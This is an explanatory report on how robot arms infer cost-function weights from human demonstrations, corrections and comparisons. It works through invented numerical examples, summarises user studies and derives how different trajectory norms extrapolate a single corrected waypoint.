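# Learning a Robot's Cost Function from Demonstrations and from Corrections

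## Cost functions, and why a robot has to learn them from people

Robots that plan their own movements usually do so by minimising a cost function, a formula that gives every possible movement a number, with lower numbers for better movements. An engineer can write the formula by hand, or the robot can estimate it from the people it works for. They may lead the robot through a whole movement, adjust a movement it has already planned, or pick the better of two movements.

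The example throughout is a robot arm carrying a cup across a table with a laptop in the way. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) asked 26 students to teach such an arm, a JACO2 with seven joints, three things: to keep the cup close to the table, over the table, and away from the laptop. The scene has since become a common test bed. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a version with a person standing beside the table.

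### From weights to motion

A configuration is the set of the arm's joint angles, seven numbers for this arm, and it determines where every part of the arm is. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of configurations from the start of a motion to its end. A waypoint is the configuration at one time step of a trajectory.

A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, such as its length, its closeness to the laptop or the tilt of the cup. The usual method is to measure the property at each waypoint and add up the results. For the tilt of a coffee cup, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives a short program that computes one minus a measure of how nearly vertical the gripper is at each time step, then sums the results over the trajectory. A gripper that stays vertical scores zero, and every tilted step adds to the total. A list of features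 can include some that nobody cares about. For an arm carrying coffee, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists features for the laptop, the table, the person and the cup's tilt, but also the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker.

Written together, the features form a list of numbers φ(ξ). The cost function multiplies each by a weight and adds:

cost(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

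A weight sets how much each unit of its feature contributes to the cost, and an irrelevant feature gets a weight of zero. Only the ratios between weights affect the motion, since doubling all of them doubles every cost and leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. However, the cost can depend only on what the features measure. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, consider a person who wants the arm to avoid the laptop when the cup is open but does not mind when the cup is closed. No weight on distance to the laptop alone can express this preference.

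Given the weights, a trajectory optimiser searches for the trajectory with the lowest cost. TrajOpt, the one used in Zhang and Dragan's experiments, treats the joint angles at every time step as unknowns. It minimises the squared joint velocities plus any other costs the user adds, and rules out collisions (Schulman, Lee and colleagues, 2013, *Finding Locally Optimal, Collision-Free Trajectories with Sequential Convex Optimization*). The full problem has many local optima, which are trajectories that no small change would improve. TrajOpt therefore solves a series of simpler approximations and settles at one of these optima, though a quite different route might still be better. Computing a trajectory from the weights is now fast. A typical arm plan took 100 to 200 milliseconds in 2013, while Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026), in *cuRoboV2-Fast*, report a mean of 4.4 milliseconds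 on a single graphics card for an arm holding a 3 kg load.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the weights affect which of two trajectories the robot chooses. The cost has two features, path length and closeness to the laptop. The weight on path length is fixed at 1, and the weight on closeness varies.

| Trajectory | Path length | Closeness to laptop | Cost, laptop weight 0 | Cost, laptop weight 2 |
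|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Around the laptop | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The robot goes straight over the laptop when the laptop weight is 0 and around it when the weight is 2. It switches at a weight of about 0.57, where the two paths have equal costs.

### Why designers cannot simply write the weights down

Suppose a designer watches this scene, tries a laptop weight of 1, sees the cup go around the laptop and is satisfied. Then somebody moves the laptop, and the length of the detour increases from 1.4 to 2.0. The detour now has a cost of 2.1 and the straight path a cost of 1.8, so the cup passes over the keyboard. A weight of 2 would fix this scene, but it would also make the arm swing wider everywhere else, perhaps towards the person at the table, and then the designer would have to revisit the weight on distance to the person too.

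Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, measured how much trouble this causes. Sixty people, recruited online, used sliders to set four weights for a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm: closeness to a person's head, to the person's torso and to a vase, and distance from the table. In one condition, they looked for a single set of weights that worked in all the training environments. In the other, they tuned the weights for each environment separately, and a program combined the results. The single set took longer to find and produced more regret, which is the extra true cost of the robot's behaviour over the best behaviour available. Averaged over this study and a companion grid-world study, separate tuning cut the time by 51.4% and the regret in new environments by 69.8%. Participants struggled even though they could see the target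 trajectory on the screen and only had to find weights that produced it.

Even experts can struggle to choose weights by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning, all with advanced degrees, to tune eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Those who worked unaided changed their weights 50 times on average, and landers trained with the resulting weights touched down on the pad in 20% of trials. Those who saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences made 44 changes on average, and their landers touched down on the pad in 63% of trials. The groups had only five and six people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but tuning the weights clearly took a lot of work in both.

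Some tasks are less sensitive to the exact weights. In simulations of a human arm, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found that in a task of reacting to a signal, any weight between 0.5 and 100 on the bonus for success gave perfect accuracy, as long as the simulation did not penalize effort. Once it did, the balance between effort and distance began to matter, and too large a weight on effort made the task fail. This fits the laptop example. Exact weights matter when features compete, and they compete all the time when a cup has to get past a laptop without a long detour.

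Even a skilled designer with better tuning tools may not know the right weights. Zhang and Dragan point out that how a robot should move around its users is up to those users, who differ, for instance, in how far away they want it to stay. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, add that preferences can change from task to task and even from day to day. The right weights therefore depend on the user, who cannot write them down either but can recognise a bad motion and show a better one.

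### Inferring the cost from behaviour

Planning computes a trajectory from a cost function, and inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, inferring a cost function that would explain observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem by that name in 1998, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, and control engineers call it inverse optimal control. Most papers on it use a reward to be maximised, which is a cost with its sign reversed. Results in this report are all given as costs.

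A cost function also applies in places where the person gave no guidance, which is an advantage over storing the motion the person showed and replaying it. Losey and colleagues note that if someone moves the arm closer to one table, a robot that has learned a cost for height above tables will also pass closer to the next one.

Many cost functions can explain the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the table above, every laptop weight over 0.57 sends the cup around the laptop, so the detour alone cannot distinguish a weight of 1 from a weight of 10. Setting every weight to zero explains any behaviour, because it makes all trajectories equally good. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) may never find the expert's weights, but it produces behaviour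 that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own unknown cost function. This guarantee covers only the task the expert demonstrated. If the laptop is moved, as above, weights of 1 and 2 again lead to different motions.

People can supply the evidence in several forms, called guidance channels. A demonstration is a complete trajectory given as an example of good behaviour, for instance by leading the arm by hand from start to finish. A correction is a change the person makes to part of a trajectory that the robot has planned or is carrying out. In a comparison, the robot shows two trajectories and the person chooses the better one. Corrections became popular largely because demonstrations are hard to give on an arm, since the person has to coordinate many joints over time. Zhang and Dragan observe that most people can, however, easily put the arm into one good configuration.

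### A model of people who choose imperfectly

People slip, hesitate and push the arm further than they meant to. A robot that treated every piece of guidance as flawless would draw firm conclusions from accidents. The standard remedy is to treat guidance as a noisy choice, in which the person picks an option c with probability

P(c) ∝ exp(−β × cost(c)).

Dividing each of these values by their sum over all the options turns them into probabilities. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to choosing the lowest-cost option every time. With two options, the probabilities for a given β depend only on the difference in cost. The person chooses almost at random when the costs are nearly equal and rarely picks an option that is much worse, which is roughly how people behave.

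Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the same formula covers demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and several other kinds of feedback, provided one specifies the person's options and the trajectory each option stands for. Psychologists and economists had used the formula long before. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from a weaker assumption than that people calculate exactly. If we know only that someone's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best, the formula gives the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. A wider margin means a lower β. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, still uses the model.

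Suppose the robot shows a person the two trajectories in the table, and the person picks the one around the laptop. If the person's laptop weight is 2, the chosen trajectory's cost is 1.0 lower than the other's, and with β = 1 the model gives this choice a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. If the weight is 0, meaning the person is indifferent to the laptop, the chosen trajectory's cost is 0.4 higher, and the probability is still 1/(1 + e^0.4), about 0.40.

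What the robot should conclude depends on what it assumed beforehand. Its prior is the probability it gives each candidate set of weights before any guidance arrives. Say it gives the laptop weight of 2 a prior of 0.1 and the weight of 0 the remaining 0.9. (Losey and colleagues start one of their simulations with the same 0.1 on the true preference.) Bayesian updating multiplies each prior by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed choice, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

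0.1 × 0.73 / (0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.40) ≈ 0.17.

The new probabilities are the robot's belief, which becomes the prior for the next piece of guidance. One choice has moved the belief from 0.10 to 0.17. Under the same assumptions, and with each choice made independently, four such choices would raise it above 0.5.

If the robot instead assumes β = 5, a much more reliable person, the two probabilities become 0.99 and 0.12, and the same choice raises its belief from 0.10 to 0.48. β is an assumption about people, and if it is too high, the robot treats one careless answer as strong evidence. β also can't be separated from the weights by watching choices, because the formula contains only their product, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones produce the same choices.

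In practice, the robot's belief has to cover every possible weight vector, not just two candidates. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) shows how to compute such a belief from a prior and an expert's actions. The exact calculation is often intractable, and many robots keep only a single best estimate.

Although one formula covers every channel, the choice of channel may affect more than how much the robot learns. Applying the formula requires knowing what a piece of guidance stands for, which is clearer for some channels than for others. Suppose two people both want the cup kept away from the laptop. One leads the arm all the way around the laptop. The other lets the robot start, then takes hold of the arm halfway and drags it aside. As Ngui and colleagues point out, dragging the arm also lengthens the path, changes the arm's posture and moves it relative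 to the table's edge. Will the robot learn the same cost function from both people?

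## What a demonstration says and what a correction leaves out

Suppose the person who leads the arm around the laptop and the person who only drags it aside produce the same trajectory. The robot should still draw different conclusions, because what a choice reveals depends on the alternatives. The first person could have taken the arm anywhere, while the second could have dragged it more, less or in another direction, but could not choose where the motion started or ended.

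### Choice sets and groundings

Jeon and colleagues add two things to the noisy-choice formula to capture this difference. The choice set C contains the options that the robot assumes the person had. The grounding ψ translates each option into a robot trajectory, since only trajectories have costs. If a person can press the robot's off switch, for example, C has two options: pressing it and leaving it alone. ψ translates pressing it into the motion so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone into the motion the robot had planned. The robot can compute the cost of both, so it can learn from the person's choice.

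The probability that a person with weights w chooses option c is then

P(c | w) = exp(−β cost(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(−β cost(ψ(c′))), summing over every option c′ in C.

The numerator depends only on what the person did, while the denominator covers every action the robot's model treats as possible for them and changes with the kind of guidance.

For a demonstration ξ_D, the choice set is every possible trajectory, and each option simply stands for itself:

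P(ξ_D | w) = exp(−β cost(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(−β cost(ξ)), summing over all trajectories ξ.

In a correction, the person moves one waypoint of the robot's trajectory ξ_R by a displacement Δq. The choice set is all the displacements they could have given that same waypoint. The grounding ψ(Δq) is the robot's trajectory bent to pass through the new configuration, with the change spread smoothly over the other waypoints and both ends fixed:

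P(Δq | w) = exp(−β cost(ψ(Δq))) / Σ exp(−β cost(ψ(Δq′))), summing over all displacements Δq′.

The robot can also treat the person's trajectory ξ_I as an improvement, meaning that it is better than the robot's own and nothing more. The choice set then has two members:

P(ξ_I | w) = exp(−β cost(ξ_I)) / [exp(−β cost(ξ_I)) + exp(−β cost(ξ_R))].

This is the formula for a comparison, with the robot's trajectory as one option and the person's as the other.

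In an ordinary comparison, the robot knows the choice set because it showed the person both options. For demonstrations and corrections, it has to assume the choice set. Jeon and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the person searches through far more options than anyone could show them, but also a risk, because the robot may assume the wrong set.

### One path, three readings

This example again uses invented numbers. Each path has a score for laptop exposure and a score for length, and r is the laptop weight divided by the length weight.

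| Path | Laptop exposure | Length | Cost, with length weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's path | 3 | 6 | 3r + 6 |
| Person's path | 1 | 7 | r + 7 |
| Wide path | 0 | 10 | 10 |

We assume for now that the person never makes mistakes, which corresponds to a very large β. The path they choose must then cost no more than any alternative in the choice set, and each alternative may rule out some weights. The weights that remain form the feasible set.

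If the robot treats the person's path as an improvement on its own, it compares only those two paths, so r + 7 ≤ 3r + 6, which gives r ≥ 1/2. The person accepted one extra unit of length to remove two units of exposure, so a unit of exposure must matter to them at least half as much as a unit of length. The comparison sets no upper limit on r.

If the robot treats the same path as a demonstration, the wide path is also an alternative, so r + 7 ≤ 10 and r ≤ 3. The person could have removed the last unit of exposure by adding three units of length, but chose not to.

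Without this cap, the robot can overshoot. Suppose the person's true ratio is 1 but the robot learns a ratio of 5, which the improvement reading allows. On its next attempt, the robot takes the wide path, because at a ratio of 5 that path costs 10 and the person's path costs 12. At the true ratio, the wide path still costs 10 but the person's path costs 8, so the robot's choice has a regret of 2, and the person has to push the arm back in.

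A correction gives the same cap if a different push on the same waypoint would have produced the wide path. This could be true if the wide path passes the laptop on the same side as the robot's path but further out, since the person could have dragged the arm that far and chose to stop earlier. But if the wide path goes around the other side of the laptop, there may be no push on that waypoint that would produce it. In that case, the robot can't count the wide path as an option the person turned down.

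Other pushes may still put an upper limit on r. Suppose that dragging the waypoint slightly further would have given a path with scores (0.5, 8), and dragging it slightly less far would have given one with scores (2, 6.2). Since the person chose (1, 7) over both, r is at least 0.8 and at most 2. Comparing the chosen push with even closer alternatives would narrow the range further, if people could aim that precisely. The choice set of a demonstration also includes all these paths. So if the path is the same and the person makes no mistakes, a demonstration narrows the weights at least as much as a correction does, and a correction narrows them at least as much as an improvement does.

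Real people do make mistakes, so the robot needs the probabilities. With β = 1 and only the three paths in the table, the person's choice has these probabilities:

| Ratio r | Read as an improvement | Read as a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Both readings make a ratio of 0 less plausible than a ratio of 1, by similar amounts. Only the demonstration reading also makes a ratio of 5 less plausible than 1. Under the improvement reading, the probability keeps rising with r, so a robot that looked only for the most probable weights would raise the laptop weight without limit. The robot needs a prior or further guidance to keep the weight bounded.

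### What the robot no longer learns

Jeon and colleagues illustrate another loss of information with a grid world in which a robot must pass a rug to reach a goal. The cost has three features: going on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. A demonstration that avoids the rug rules out weights that favour going on it. It also rules out weights that favour dirt, because some of the alternative paths graze the rug, and weights that make the goal undesirable, because some never reach it. The robot learns much the same about the rug from a correction, but it learns nothing about the goal because every corrected path ends there.

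This is because a feature with the same value for every option contributes the same factor to the formula's numerator and to every term of its denominator, and the factor cancels out. For example, if the cup stays level however the person pushes the arm, the robot cannot learn from the push how much they mind a tilted cup.

However, this loss comes from fixing the end of the trajectory, and people's actual corrections can reveal a lot about the goal. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a seven-joint arm as it picked up and placed objects. People could pause the robot and give it a new path from that point on, so the end was free to move. Wang and Fitzgerald treated each correction as better than the motion it replaced, and compared the two at 30 matched points. They trained a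 neural network and a weighted sum of features, the kind of cost function used here, on these comparisons. They then tested how closely each model's estimate of the goal matched the true one, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The neural network scored 0.07 on corrections it had not seen, and the weighted sum scored 1.57. Both models learned from the true goals during training, which a robot in someone's kitchen would not have.

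A correction also leaves out most of the trajectory. On a seven-joint arm, a trajectory with ten waypoints consists of 70 joint angles. A person who demonstrates sets all of them, while a person who corrects one waypoint sets only seven, and the robot has to guess the rest. Zhang and Dragan call this a big loss of information, and it can distort even the weakest reading. The scores (1, 7) above assume that the robot knows the person's whole path. If the robot guessed the other waypoints badly and arrived at (2.5, 7), the improvement reading would give r ≥ 2 instead of r ≥ 1/2, which would rule out r = 1 even if that were the true ratio.

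A person who corrects a robot may also stop as soon as the motion is good enough. Wang and Fitzgerald point out that a correction can be an acceptable recovery from wherever the robot had ended up, rather than what the person would have wanted from the beginning, so they avoid treating corrections as optimal. Zhang and Dragan's basic assumption is likewise only that the corrected trajectory has a lower cost than the original.

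Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They define a demonstration as optimal behaviour given independently of anything the robot did, and a correction as a change that improves a particular piece of robot behaviour. In their simulations, they used the same expert behaviour for both. They ranked it above the robot's original attempt when it served as a correction, and above random behaviour when it served as a demonstration. They also tried comparing demonstrations with other imperfect attempts, but comparing them with random behaviour worked better.

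This differs from the formula, which compares a demonstration with every possible trajectory. A seven-joint arm has far too many trajectories to add up, so practical methods approximate the sum, and the approximation affects what the robot learns. In the laptop example, most random paths would be much worse than the person's, so comparing the person's path with them would teach the robot little about the ratio. The cap of 3 would disappear unless the sample happened to include something like the wide path.

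Finally, a correction gives little information about routes far from the robot's current one. If the planner has chosen to pass to the left of the laptop, every option in the choice set is a bent version of that path. A person who would much prefer the right may be unable to express this with a push, but could demonstrate it by leading the arm around the right.

### How hard it is to demonstrate

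However, a correction always gives the robot new information. The robot planned the path (3, 6) because it estimated that the ratio was at most 1/2, and the correction shows that the ratio is at least 1/2. A demonstration by someone who has not seen the robot's plan may only confirm the robot's existing estimate. But the main argument for corrections is that they take less effort and skill than demonstrations, and the evidence for this is mixed.

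Zhang and Dragan cite *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) as evidence that demonstrating is difficult. In that study, 34 students with no background in robotics or machine learning taught a humanoid robot by moving its seven-joint arm. In one condition, the robot recorded the whole motion. In another, it recorded the arm's configuration only when the student said "Record frame", then joined these keyframes into a motion. Each student taught a task with a clear goal, such as stacking a block or closing a box, and a gesture, such as a salute.

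Of the 34 students, 16 taught their task successfully with whole trajectories and only 9 with keyframes. This suggests that coordinating the joints over time was not the main problem, since keyframes should then have made the tasks easier. Whole trajectories were also quicker, taking 19 seconds per demonstration rather than 34 seconds. Students who used keyframes often forgot the ones needed to move the arm around an obstacle. However, students practised more before recording whole trajectories, and more than half of them still fell short of full success. Two animation experts also rated the keyframe gestures higher on average, although the difference was statistically significant on only one of three scales. Akgun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of moving such an arm smoothly.

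In the last condition, which was the most like a correction, 22 of the students edited the keyframes of a skill that almost worked, such as a touch that missed by a few centimetres. Fourteen succeeded and only two failed outright, the best result in the study. By then they had already taught the robot in three other ways, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But when asked, 12 said that starting from a rough skill made teaching easier than giving the first demonstration themselves, and 5 said it made it harder. These results support corrections better than the comparison between trajectories and keyframes does, because they suggest that having an existing motion to fix helps.

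Newer studies suggest that people find it easy to lead an arm by hand but do not always do it well. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a Franka arm three tasks by leading it by hand, using a joystick and making hand gestures. They recorded 168 demonstrations and replayed nearly all at least three times. The table gives the percentage of replays that succeeded.

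| Task | By hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg | 88.0 | 99.2 | 92.7 |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83.0 | 80.3 | 72.2 |
| Wrap a cable | 58.1 | 53.1 | 48.8 |

All eight people chose leading the arm by hand as the easiest method, and they rated its mental demand at only 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. But when they wrapped the cable this way, about four in ten replays failed. Most failures came from slipped grasps, poor alignment and similar handling errors, and few came from misunderstanding the task.

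Leading a robot arm by hand is also physically tiring. In Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), *How to Train Your Robots?*, 12 students compared leading a seven-joint arm by hand with steering it through a virtual reality controller or a 3D mouse. They found leading it by hand the least mentally demanding but the most physically demanding, and most would have preferred one of the controllers for collecting a lot of data. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the arm itself. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024), 24 people made the same drawing with a handheld virtual marker and by guiding a robot arm, and reported a significantly lower workload with the marker.

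With simple controls, demonstrating can be one of the easier ways to teach. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) had 72 people teach a simulated lunar lander in four ways. Flying the lander with four keys was among the least mentally demanding, along with giving a thumbs up or down, and marking the best part of a recorded flight was the most demanding. Koppol and colleagues put corrections in the same category as marking, but nobody in the study corrected a flight, so the result is weak evidence that corrections are demanding. None of these studies compares correcting a single waypoint with demonstrating a whole trajectory on the same arm, which would be the most direct test.

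### Demonstrations have flaws too

These failures are a problem for the demonstration reading because its extra information depends on the assumption that the person's path is close to optimal. If the path is clumsy, some of that information is false.

Suppose the person wants the path (1, 7), but their hand wobbles and they lead the arm along (1, 7.8). The intended path is in the choice set, has the same exposure, and is shorter, so a robot that believed the person never made mistakes would have to conclude that they do not mind extra length, or even like it. The improvement reading instead gives r ≥ 0.9, which still includes the true ratio of 1, and it stays correct as long as the person's path is better than the robot's.

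A realistic β removes most of this problem when errors are random. With β = 1 and a true ratio of 1, the wobbly path is still 45% as probable as the clean one, so the robot would infer little from it. A realistic β helps less when everyone makes the same kind of error. *Characterizing Input Methods* (2019) cites earlier findings that demonstrations led by hand contain unnecessary movement and that those given by remote control can be inconsistent. If most people's paths are longer than they intended, more demonstrations will only make the robot more confident that length hardly matters. People who are new to robots may be especially error-prone. Li and colleagues left all six non-experts' demonstrations out of their analysis of data quality because the demonstrations were so noisy and varied so much from person to person.

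Sometimes the recording is flawed. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to press down on a bottle of hand sanitiser. When people led the arm by hand, the robot recorded where the gripper went but not how hard they pressed, and its first replay failed. The corrected replay worked, but the motion was jerky. A cost function learned from that replay could penalise jerkiness less than anyone wanted.

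The robot may also be wrong about the person's options. Perhaps the person never thought of the wide path, or could not reach far enough to lead the arm along it. If their true ratio is 5, they would have preferred the wide path, but the robot sees them take (1, 7) and concludes that the ratio is at most 3. The improvement reading, r ≥ 1/2, is less precise but still correct. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some wrong choice sets do a lot of damage, while others, under certain conditions, cause no regret on average. However, the study mostly drew its choice sets at random, and the options that people overlook are unlikely to be random. It suggests that a robot could check with the person when their guidance looks implausible given the options it has assumed.

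Corrections avoid some of these flaws. The person sets only one configuration, and the planner supplies the rest of the path without wobble. But the planner computed those other waypoints using the weights that the person has just shown to be wrong, so the robot still has to infer how many of them should move, and how far.

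## From one corrected waypoint to a whole intended trajectory

When a person corrects one waypoint, they have a whole trajectory in mind, called the intended trajectory. The robot's estimate of it is an extrapolation from the correction. The robot could move only the corrected waypoint, bend the whole path, or do something in between. Zhang and Dragan treat each of these options as the trajectory closest to the robot's current one that passes through the corrected waypoint and keeps the same start and end. Which option is closest depends on how the distance between trajectories is measured.

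### Finding the closest trajectory

We can follow one joint at a time, so that a trajectory is a list of numbers, one for each time step from 0 to T. As before, ξ_R is the robot's trajectory and ξ_I the person's, which the robot now has to estimate. Let d = ξ_I − ξ_R be the list of changes, and suppose the person moves the waypoint at time t by Δq. The robot then has to

minimise ½ dᵀAd, subject to d_0 = 0, d_t = Δq and d_T = 0.

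The matrix A has one row and one column for each waypoint. The squared size of a change d is dᵀAd, so A determines which patterns of change count as large. This measure of distance between trajectories is called the norm. If every nonzero change has a positive size, there is exactly one closest trajectory.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint an unknown number, its Lagrange multiplier, and add the constraints to the quantity being minimised:

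L = ½ dᵀAd + γd_0 + λ(d_t − Δq) + κd_T.

At the solution, all the derivatives of L are zero. The derivatives with respect to γ, λ and κ simply give back the three constraints. The derivatives with respect to the changes d give

Ad + c = 0, where c = (γ, 0, …, 0, λ, 0, …, 0, κ).

Multiplying by the inverse of A gives the extrapolation:

d = −A⁻¹c, and therefore ξ_I = ξ_R − A⁻¹c.

The three multipliers are still unknown, but there are three constraints to determine them.

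The list c is zero everywhere except at the start, the corrected waypoint and the end, so any other waypoint that moves does so because of A⁻¹. Each column of A⁻¹ describes how the whole trajectory shifts in response to a pull on one waypoint. The multiplier λ sets the pull on the corrected waypoint, while γ and κ set the pulls that hold the two ends in place. The trajectory can be pictured as an elastic band pinned at both ends. A describes how tightly neighbouring points on the band are tied together, and A⁻¹ describes the band's shape when someone pulls on one of them.

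The closest trajectory is also the most probable one, given the corrected waypoint and the two fixed ends, if before the correction the robot gives each possible change d a probability proportional to exp(−½ dᵀAd). This is a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix A⁻¹, which describes how strongly any two waypoints tend to move together. So a designer who picks a norm is assuming something about what people usually mean when they move a waypoint.

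### Three norms and what they assume

In this example, a path has seven waypoints, all with a sideways offset of 0, and the person moves the middle one to 3. The table shows how this correction extrapolates to the rest of the path under the three norms that Zhang and Dragan describe, with three settings of the last norm.

| Norm | Offsets of the seven waypoints |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 |
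| Velocity | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.5 | 0, 0.00, 0.41, 3, 0.41, 0.00, 0 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0, 0.39, 1.82, 3, 1.82, 0.39, 0 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 2 | 0, 1.17, 2.44, 3, 2.44, 1.17, 0 |

For the Euclidean norm, A is the identity matrix, and dᵀAd is the sum of the squared changes. Moving any other waypoint would add to this sum, so the rest stay where they are. A robot that uses this norm assumes that the person meant to change only the corrected waypoint. If the offsets are in centimetres and the waypoints are a tenth of a second apart, the arm jumps sideways at 30 cm per second and then straight back at the same speed. Zhang and Dragan doubt that people intend this when they correct a smooth trajectory. They add that the jerky path may hardly be better than the original if the person also cares about smoothness.

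The velocity norm measures how much the change varies from one waypoint to the next. Its matrix has 2 on the diagonal, −1 in the places next to the diagonal, and 0 elsewhere. With both ends fixed, dᵀAd is the sum of the squared differences between consecutive offsets. At a waypoint i that has no constraint, the equation Ad + c = 0 becomes

2d_i − d_(i−1) − d_(i+1) = 0,

so each offset is the average of its two neighbours. The only way to satisfy this at every free waypoint is for the offsets to form straight lines between the constrained ones, which gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The squared size of this change is 6, because each of the six steps contributes 1. The spike in the Euclidean row would have a squared size of 18 under the same norm.

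We can check this against the general solution. Substituting the offsets into Ad + c = 0 gives γ = 1, λ = −2 and κ = 1. Since d = −A⁻¹c, λ multiplies the middle column of A⁻¹, (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5), by 2, which gives (1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1). The first and last columns of A⁻¹ add up to 1 at every waypoint, so the end constraints subtract 1 everywhere. The result is again 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

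With this norm, the robot assumes that the person wanted a gradual detour over the whole motion. The detour still has a corner at the corrected waypoint, where the arm switches abruptly from moving outwards to moving back. A norm based on acceleration would round off this corner. If only the positions of the two ends are fixed, minimising the squared accelerations gives offsets of about 0, 1.42, 2.53, 3, 2.53, 1.42, 0.

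For the Gaussian kernel, the designer specifies A⁻¹ directly. The entry for waypoints i and j is proportional to exp(−(i − j)²/2σ²), so waypoints move together less the further apart they are. With σ = 1, the entry is 1 for a waypoint with itself and 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011 for waypoints one, two and three steps apart. Let b be the pull on the middle waypoint and a the pull on each end. The ends stay at 0 if a + 0.011b = 0, ignoring the tiny effect of one end on the other, and the middle reaches 3 if b + 0.022a = 3. This gives b ≈ 3.00 and a ≈ −0.033. The offset is then 1.820 − 0.005 ≈ 1.82 next to the corrected waypoint and 0.406 − 0.020 ≈ 0.39 one step further out.

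The width σ sets how far the correction reaches. At σ = 0.5 the result is close to the Euclidean one, and at σ = 2 it is wider than the velocity norm's taper. The robot treats the correction as applying to a stretch of the motion, and the designer sets the length of that stretch by choosing σ. Since σ is measured in waypoints, a designer who doubles the number of waypoints in the same motion has to double σ to keep the same reach in seconds.

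People sometimes correct a waypoint other than the middle one. The next table shows what happens when the person moves the third waypoint to 3.

| Norm | Offsets of the seven waypoints |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Velocity | 0, 1.5, 3, 2.25, 1.5, 0.75, 0 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0, 1.60, 3, 1.85, 0.41, 0.03, 0 |

Under the velocity norm, the arm has two steps to reach the new position and four to return, so it moves outwards twice as fast as it comes back. With the kernel, the arm completes most of its return within two steps. The kernel is symmetric, but the offset just before the correction (1.60) is smaller than the one just after it (1.85) because the fixed start, only two waypoints before the correction, limits how far the path can shift.

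The choice of norm can greatly affect what the robot learns. When the person moves the middle waypoint, the seven offsets add up to 3 under the Euclidean norm and 9 under the velocity norm. A feature that adds up closeness to the laptop could therefore change about three times as much under the velocity norm, and the weights the robot learns depend on this change.

### What every norm leaves out

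With all of these norms, the extrapolated path has to pass exactly through the corrected waypoint, so a slip of the hand becomes part of the estimate. If the person meant to move the waypoint by 3 but moved it by 3.3, every other offset is also 10% too large. Zhang and Dragan note that their kernel version resembles online kernel learning, in which a program adjusts a function as each new data point arrives, but they require an exact fit to the new point. A softer version could treat the person's configuration as a noisy measurement and move the path only part of the way toward it.

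The minimisation also does not account for obstacles. A path bent away from the laptop could hit a vase, even if the corrected waypoint is well clear of it.

For an arm with seven joints, the robot can repeat the calculation for each joint. Under the velocity norm, the change in each joint angle tapers linearly, but the change in the cup's position may not, because it depends on all the angles together. If the person turned the elbow but not the wrist, the extrapolation turns the elbow along the rest of the path and leaves the wrist angles unchanged.

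Finally, the trajectory's ends are fixed, so the person cannot ask for a different goal. They also cannot ask for a slower motion, because every waypoint keeps its time step.

### Where the three norms come from

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, taught a two-armed Baxter robot to move items at a grocery checkout. In one of their examples, the robot plans to carry a knife close to some flowers. Baxter's motors can cancel the weight of its arm, so the person can take hold of it and move the bad waypoint to a better place. Leaving the other waypoints where they were is the Euclidean extrapolation. Five people trained the robot on ten tasks. On average, they corrected two waypoints per task and chose a better trajectory from a ranked list three times per task. They relied more on moving waypoints for harder tasks.

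*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended the system to a PR2 robot, whose hardware has no such mode. The person instead drags the waypoint to a new place on a screen.

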